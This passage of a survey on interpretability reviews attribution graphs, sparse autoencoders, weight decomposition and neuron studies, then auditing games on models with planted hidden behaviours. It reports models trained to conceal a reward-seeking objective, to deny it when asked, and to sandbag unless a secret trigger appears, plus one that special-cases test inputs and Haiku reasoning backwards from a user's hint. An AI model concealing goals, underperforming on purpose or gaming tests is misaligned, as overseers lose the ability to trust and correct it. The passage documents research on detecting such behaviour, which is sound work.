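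Another approach is to replace the attention layers too. Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders, whose features move information between positions, but errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the graphs. In 2026, Shu and colleagues proposed "complete" replacement models, which are meant to account for attention as well. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) analyzes the attention heads directly. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, it finds small sets of directions in the queries and keys that carry a particular kind of information, such as a word's category, and calculates how much each contributes to the attention score.

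### Open tools and automatic descriptions

Outside researchers could not build graphs of Haiku because its weights are not public. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for open-weight models, with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. The library can build and display a graph, and test it by changing feature activations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later introduced a set of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a separate open library for cross-layer transcoders.

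Training the transcoders requires significant compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that it would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for a larger transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter version.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) also applied the method to image generators in *DifFRACT*. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. In ten of their experiments, people judged the images without knowing which came from an intervention. Blind judging is a useful safeguard when researchers choose their own examples.

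Interpreting the graphs by hand remains slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) was an early attempt to automate this. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the process for Llama 3.1 8B. It builds graphs from the model's own neurons, so it doesn't require training transcoders or adding error terms. For each neuron, it calculates which words in the prompt activated the neuron and which possible next tokens the neuron promoted. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, although a person still chooses the number of groups.

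A language model writes a description of each group, and a second model uses the description to predict the group's measured effects. A description scores higher when the predictions match the measurements more closely. On groups that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt, the language model's descriptions of what activated a group averaged 0.774, and an expert's averaged 0.779. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the language model averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because Arora and colleagues used the best of its 20 attempts.

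The complete system found a "Dallas Texas" group in Llama. Turning it off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. This is evidence that the group contributes to the answer, but turning off most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers.

Arora and colleagues also examined a prompt that sometimes led Llama to tell a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. Turning off a group that responded to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent, so that group normally helped to prevent them. Doubling a group that responded to "ridiculous", the user's description of earlier advice, raised the rate to 90 per cent. These groups give developers specific clues to why the prompt produces harmful answers. But like the original method, the system does not trace influence through attention's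 queries and keys.

### Checking a model's written reasoning

Attribution graphs can show whether a step in a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind it. Lindsey and colleagues compared two problems, the first of which was to find the square root of 0.64. Haiku's graph contained features for the square root of 64, as its written working implied. The second problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and Haiku could not easily calculate that cosine. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5.

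Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggested answer also changed the written reasoning so that it led to the new number. On the square-root problem, by contrast, Haiku always reached the correct answer. Changing the suggested answer required only the model's outputs, so an auditor could have detected the hint's influence this way without a graph. The graph also showed the calculation that connected the hint to the false step, but it could not show why Haiku had used the hint, because the attention patterns were frozen. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often would not have.

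Written reasoning can run to thousands of words, too many to check by hand. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically compares written reasoning with the model's internal computation. For each sentence, the system selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It builds a small attribution graph from these tokens and compresses the graph into a vector. It then links the vectors from all the sentences into one structure and builds a second structure from the model's average activations on the same sentences. The system treats a large distance between the two structures as a sign that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

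Shen and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing detectors on four datasets. But the datasets label reasoning as unfaithful by observable signs, so they can't show whether the method would catch unfaithful reasoning that looks entirely sound. The method also gives only one score for the whole text. That score could help an auditor choose which answers to examine, but someone would still have to trace the suspicious steps to find out what the model computed instead.

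## Attempts to decompose a whole language model

Each attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku covers the model's computation on one prompt, and it relies on a substitute for the MLP layers that leaves part of that computation unexplained. To describe the whole model, researchers need one set of parts that works for every prompt. They have looked for these parts in a model's activations, weights and individual neurons.

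### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) decompose a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. A year later they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet.

Many of the features were easy to label, but the approximation loses information that the model uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute.

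Larger SAEs also tend to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. The features they find therefore depend partly on how many the researchers allow. In the extreme case, an SAE could give every training text its own feature, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly but reveal nothing general about the model.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had also done poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. An ordinary linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did worse on these unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. *Methodological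 disaster zone* mentions that SAEs also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights, rather than the activations, of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). They decompose all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, but not the matrix that converts between tokens and vectors, which holds more than half of the parameters.

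VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of simple parts and a remainder, Δ, which training keeps small:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Given an activation vector x, part c contributes U_c (V_c · x), where U_c and V_c are vectors. It measures how far x points along V_c and writes a proportional amount along U_c.

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Any set of parts that includes the needed ones should reproduce the model's output. Finally, each part should be as simple as possible. The form of the parts already makes them fairly simple, and a penalty on how often the model needs each part discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs.

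The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose part A raises the logit of "her" by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes them together would wrongly make both seem unnecessary. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 3, which shows that A matters.

The same requirement rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have one part for each training text that produces the right output on that text when all the others are removed. These parts would not explain how the model works. They would pass a test that removes all the other parts, but fail if some of those parts stayed in and interfered.

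To apply this requirement, a second network estimates the causal importance g of each part at each token, from 0 for a removable part to 1 for a necessary one. Training then multiplies each part by a number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength from none to full. There are far too many combinations of strengths to test, and random samples can miss the harmful ones. VPD therefore adds an adversarial step, which searches for the combination that does the most damage, and trains the parts to withstand it.

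### How much the parts recover

The final decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table shows the model's loss with different sets of parts. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that had been used when the model first reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
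| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Even these small increases in loss matter, because late in training a model needs a lot of compute for a small improvement. With only the parts that VPD marks as needed, the model performs as it did about an eighth of the way through training. This still compares well with the 10 per cent for GPT-4, where the SAE replaced only one layer, but the comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

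The parts were less robust to the adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts matter a lot.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a powerful enough search can exploit random interference from parts that the model hardly uses. But they have no satisfying answer to how much is enough. This matters for a full audit because, without enough robustness, explanations of separate prompts may not combine into an accurate explanation of the whole model.

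They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, regardless of how the parts were counted. However, VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while standard transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's output. When both methods were trained on the same objective, VPD was no longer consistently better, though its performance depended less on whether it was tested on the objective it was trained on.

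VPD had a clearer advantage on feature splitting. As Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoders' features, judging by how well a language model could spot the one text in a group that did not activate a given part or feature.

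### Attention across several heads

VPD can split attention layers as well as MLP layers, which transcoders have struggled to do. Leaving out the adjustment for token positions, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key parts:

score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (V_Q,c · x_i)(U_Q,c · U_K,c′)(V_K,c′ · x_j)

The first and last factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the two parts, and the middle factor measures how well the parts match in that head.

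One head in the second layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, like the previous-token heads in the induction circuit. VPD traced this behaviour to a pair of parts that extend across several heads. Removing the query part of this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no noticeable effect. The information these heads read from the previous token seems to be mostly different for each head, though the evidence is weak.

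The same query part also combines with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Another pair detects phrases such as "it is", but often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An analysis that treated each head as one unit could miss that a head does several of these jobs and shares each with other heads.

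### A pronoun, a bracket and an edit

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for a small set of parts that predicted "her" with everything else removed, and found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

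But when an adversarial search set how strongly the other parts were restored, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues then included the adversarial search in their selection, which gave a set of 150 parts. This set was still incomplete, because the probability of "her" was only 0.443 under the search.

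The equivalent prompt about a prince needed 160 parts, and 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt reappeared at the same positions. The smallest set for the prince also had six parts. When the researchers used those six parts on the princess prompt, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is the default unless other parts override it.

For "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The full set, selected with an adversarial search, had 158 parts, while the researchers selected only 14 without that search. Attention in the second and third layers carries information about the opening bracket to "v", and the third layer's attention partly depends on information from the second layer to locate an opening bracket. Removing the second layer's attention output from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. When only the 158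 parts were present, the same removal left the probability near 1, so that simpler test would have suggested that the second layer's attention was unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research on circuits. For example, Wang and colleagues computed their faithfulness score for the indirect-object circuit with every head outside the circuit held at its average. The score does not test what happens when some of those heads are active in other combinations.

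To further test their understanding of the model, Bushnaq and colleagues edited it by hand. They found a part that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output direction to promote the letter "o". The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused less disruption than the manual edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers say they cherry-picked this task because the model had a few parts that dealt almost only with emoticons.

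They also say that their graphs do not yet explain the model's full computation. A complete explanation would be an algorithm that could run in place of the model, but nobody can calculate an output from one of the graphs without the original model. Each connection is a single number for how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt. It does not give the function that relates the two parts, and it can be misleading. For example, if a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to the attention score has little effect, so the connection looks weak even if removing the source part would redirect the head.

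### Training a model with fewer connections

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while preserving its performance, fixing the removed parts at their average values. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

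One circuit closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. This explanation is much simpler than the 158-part set for the angled bracket, but the researchers did not search adversarially for missing parts.

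For a given model size, a sparser model is easier to understand but worse at predicting text, and a sparse model needs about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to match an ordinary one. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. A circuit in a sparse model does not show how an existing model does the same task unless the two models can be linked, and the researchers had some early success in linking them.

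### Are ordinary neurons already interpretable?

Bushnaq and colleagues developed VPD partly because neurons do not always match individual, interpretable computations. A few months later, their Goodfire colleague Cammarata proposed a working hypothesis in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had assumed.

Cammarata co-authored the 2020 paper that described a neuron in InceptionV1 responding to both cats and cars, and that found no feature the two shared. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. He also rejects the 2020 paper's example of superposition, in which a car detector's signal spread over dog neurons, because he found no later neuron that used the combination. After improvements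 to InceptionV1's architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary study of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B. He examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these "poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference, but acknowledges that the new figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which he regards as one job that grew during training.

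Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but the VPD results show that a small percentage can be misleading. In the much smaller model used for VPD, a 4.8 per cent rise in loss was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training compute.

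AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy, because the passages the model had to rule out were random text, which would rarely resemble the neuron's usual topic. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

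Researchers outside Goodfire have also found evidence in favour of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's activity with as few active units as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In a sample of cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

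Neurons can be readable without being the best tool for every job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons. That result may not apply to newer models, since Cammarata argues that changes in architecture have made neurons easier to interpret.

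The number of neurons involved is a bigger obstacle to a full account. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons had a clear description, nobody could follow all their interactions by reading the descriptions.

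The group also found that when Tigges and colleagues reported keeping 7.8 per cent of neurons, they left out an expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18 per cent, although a more efficient selection would need only 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because each model had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not tested this explanation on Goodfire's model or checked Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

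Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals. That could be true even if most neurons had a clear label, because labels don't explain how thousands of neurons work together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), adds that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

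Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the debate. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes OpenAI's interest in buying the company, which Anthropic has backed. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The neurons he discusses are all in the MLP layers, so describing every one of them would still leave the attention layers unexplained.

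## Tests on models with planted hidden behaviours

Labels for neurons and features would be most useful to an auditor if they helped to find a behaviour that nobody had described in advance. An auditing game tests whether they do. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what it is. The researchers then see whether the auditors find the behaviour and which tools help. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can check the auditors' answer.

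In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal that objective. Reward models are automated scorers that stand in for human judgement during training, and they make systematic errors. If one gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, for example, a model with this objective would add chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

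Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques used in the game. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Features can therefore lead people to a hidden objective, but a game with one model and four teams can't show how much each tool contributed. Human auditors also can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later studies have often used AI agents as auditors.

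### Asking questions about activations

One of the tools in these later studies is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains an ordinary question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the residual stream h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

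h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, and predicting the words just before or after the activations it received. All the training activations came from the original model, but Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracle on fine-tuned versions of that model.

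One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. Oracles matched or beat the best black-box method in two of three such tests.

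An oracle's answers are easy to read but hard to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list three problems: oracles invent details, give answers too vague to be wrong, and sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. In the last case, an auditor could have learned as much by reading the text. The researchers used better training questions, activations from several layers and other changes to raise the average score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. The improved oracles still frequently invented details.

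Asking an oracle repeatedly helps to filter out invented answers. In one version of the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases still had an answer.

### AuditBench

AuditBench compares activation oracles with many other tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice in ordinary conversation, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

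Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They fine-tuned others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. These models then displayed the behaviour when a prompt told them they were PRISM-4.

Many of these models readily confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a model had confessed and rewrote its replies to remove the confession. They trained one set of models to imitate the rewritten replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For another set, they also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, with a method called KTO, which reduced confessions further. With two ways of planting a behaviour and two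 ways of training against confession, there are four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous test, since the agent could succeed with nine wrong guesses. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

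With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied openings, and the audited model continued each one without the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One had the audited model write the user's messages, and the other supplied the first words of its replies. When the agent used the same three techniques without a helper model, it did no better than with chat alone.

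White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then trained with SFT not to confess. On these models, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and then with SFT. On the KTO models, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points after training on documents and 3.8 points after training on conversations. One of the five tools, which steers a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced success across all 56 models to 22.3 per cent.

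Black-box tools also did poorly on the harder models. On KTO models trained on conversations, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The plain-text tool did best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80 per cent of runs. This is unsurprising, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more such documents.

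The comparison also depends on how Sheshadri and colleagues built the tools. The agent could give the helper model hints about what to try next, but the SAE and activation-oracle tools returned a fixed analysis of 50 general prompts, and the agent could not put its own questions to the oracle. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about these tools, but weaker evidence about how much an auditor could learn from a model's internals.

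### When evidence doesn't lead to an answer

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The simplest is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

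A tool can also distract the agent. In one setting, the agent could read summaries of tests by Petri, an automated system that puts models in difficult situations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat-only agents, but found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty also misled the agent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

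The third explanation is that a clue is easier to recognise than to interpret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAE features on this model closely matched this behaviour, referring to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

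In other cases the agent did follow the clue. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Using an activation oracle instead raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper model raised it to 15. The SAE helped, but the agent found the behaviour more reliably with these other tools.

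A more capable agent might narrow this gap. But every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an auditor can recognise a model without one.

### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag (underperform deliberately) unless a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. The other three were not trained to sandbag. The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

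In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and judged only Cedar fit for release, although Cedar was sandbagging on many of the tests. One of the wrongly suspected models was a small, ordinary Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected better performance from a model of its apparent size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent.

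The probes, which followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, gave better evidence than the team realised. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But double negatives also set off the probes, and the team had no reliable way to correct for this. The probes didn't work on Oak, the other sandbagging model. The team was unsure what the probes were detecting and mostly relied on other evidence.

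In the second phase, the team could also train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether their scores on the whole test rose. Cedar improved strongly on several tests, and the team identified it. The team still got only two out of five right, partly because it ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it was sandbagging.

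An innocent model also gained 10 points from this training, and the team continued to suspect it. Training on a correct answer therefore worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They found some suspicious features, but it was unclear whether these would have helped the team win without more false alarms.

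### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

All of these games rely on planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), the evidence comes from 33 models that other researchers had used as test cases or that followed published recipes. Each had been fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. For each of the first five token positions j, the researchers averaged the change that fine-tuning had made to the activations:

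δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

They took this average over 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training subject. Even so, when they translated δ_j into tokens for the model trained on baking, the results included words such as "culinary". Adding δ_j to a model's activations during text generation made the output resemble the training data.

An agent that could see these results, and ask the models five questions before and after fine-tuning, identified the general subject of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. By contrast, the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no readable trace.

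Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring text about baking. When the researchers removed the change along δ_j, predictions on the training texts got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated and original text, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject, but some models also learned the false facts less well.

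Researchers now often mix in ordinary data for this reason. Ordinary data made up 90 per cent of the training data for the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues used, so narrow training alone is less likely to explain the oracle's success on them. But mixing may not reliably solve the problem. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

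The way a behaviour was planted mattered much more. One method, meant to be more realistic, changed some of the data in a normal stage of training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. It usually produced the models hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. In another experiment, Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the answers of models that already had the behaviour. Oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3 per cent of attempts on the new models, compared with 41.1 per cent on models trained directly. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger ones is uncertain.

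The most successful white-box methods in these two studies also compared the model with a version from before the behaviour was planted. An auditor of a frontier model may have no suitable version to compare it with.

Easily readable traces are therefore a good reason to discount many of the successes at finding planted behaviours. They don't explain why white-box tools did worse than black-box tools in AuditBench, because black-box tools can benefit from the traces too. Planted behaviours may also be harder to find in some ways. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning.

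### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that no researcher had planted. They describe a system called CHIVE that looks for surprising behaviour in a model's answers, mostly to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edits the prompt in several ways, and the model answers each version 30 times. If an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs, the agent has found something that influences it.

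In one case, a user gave Gemma 3 27B code containing a function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9, when it returns one from 2 to 11. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers turned these results into a prediction test. A second AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and a description of an edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was 15 points or less. The predictor either worked from the conversation alone or could use one tool up to five times. The tool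 was an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

None of the tools helped. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 predictions about Gemma with three different predictors.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
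| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3 8B. More tool use didn't help. The predictors changed some answers after using a tool, but the improvements and mistakes roughly cancelled out, except for Gemini, which did clearly worse with two of the tools.

One mistake by the predictor involved a request about the goals that people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

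The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 edits that changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three of them (0.6 per cent). Less direct clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

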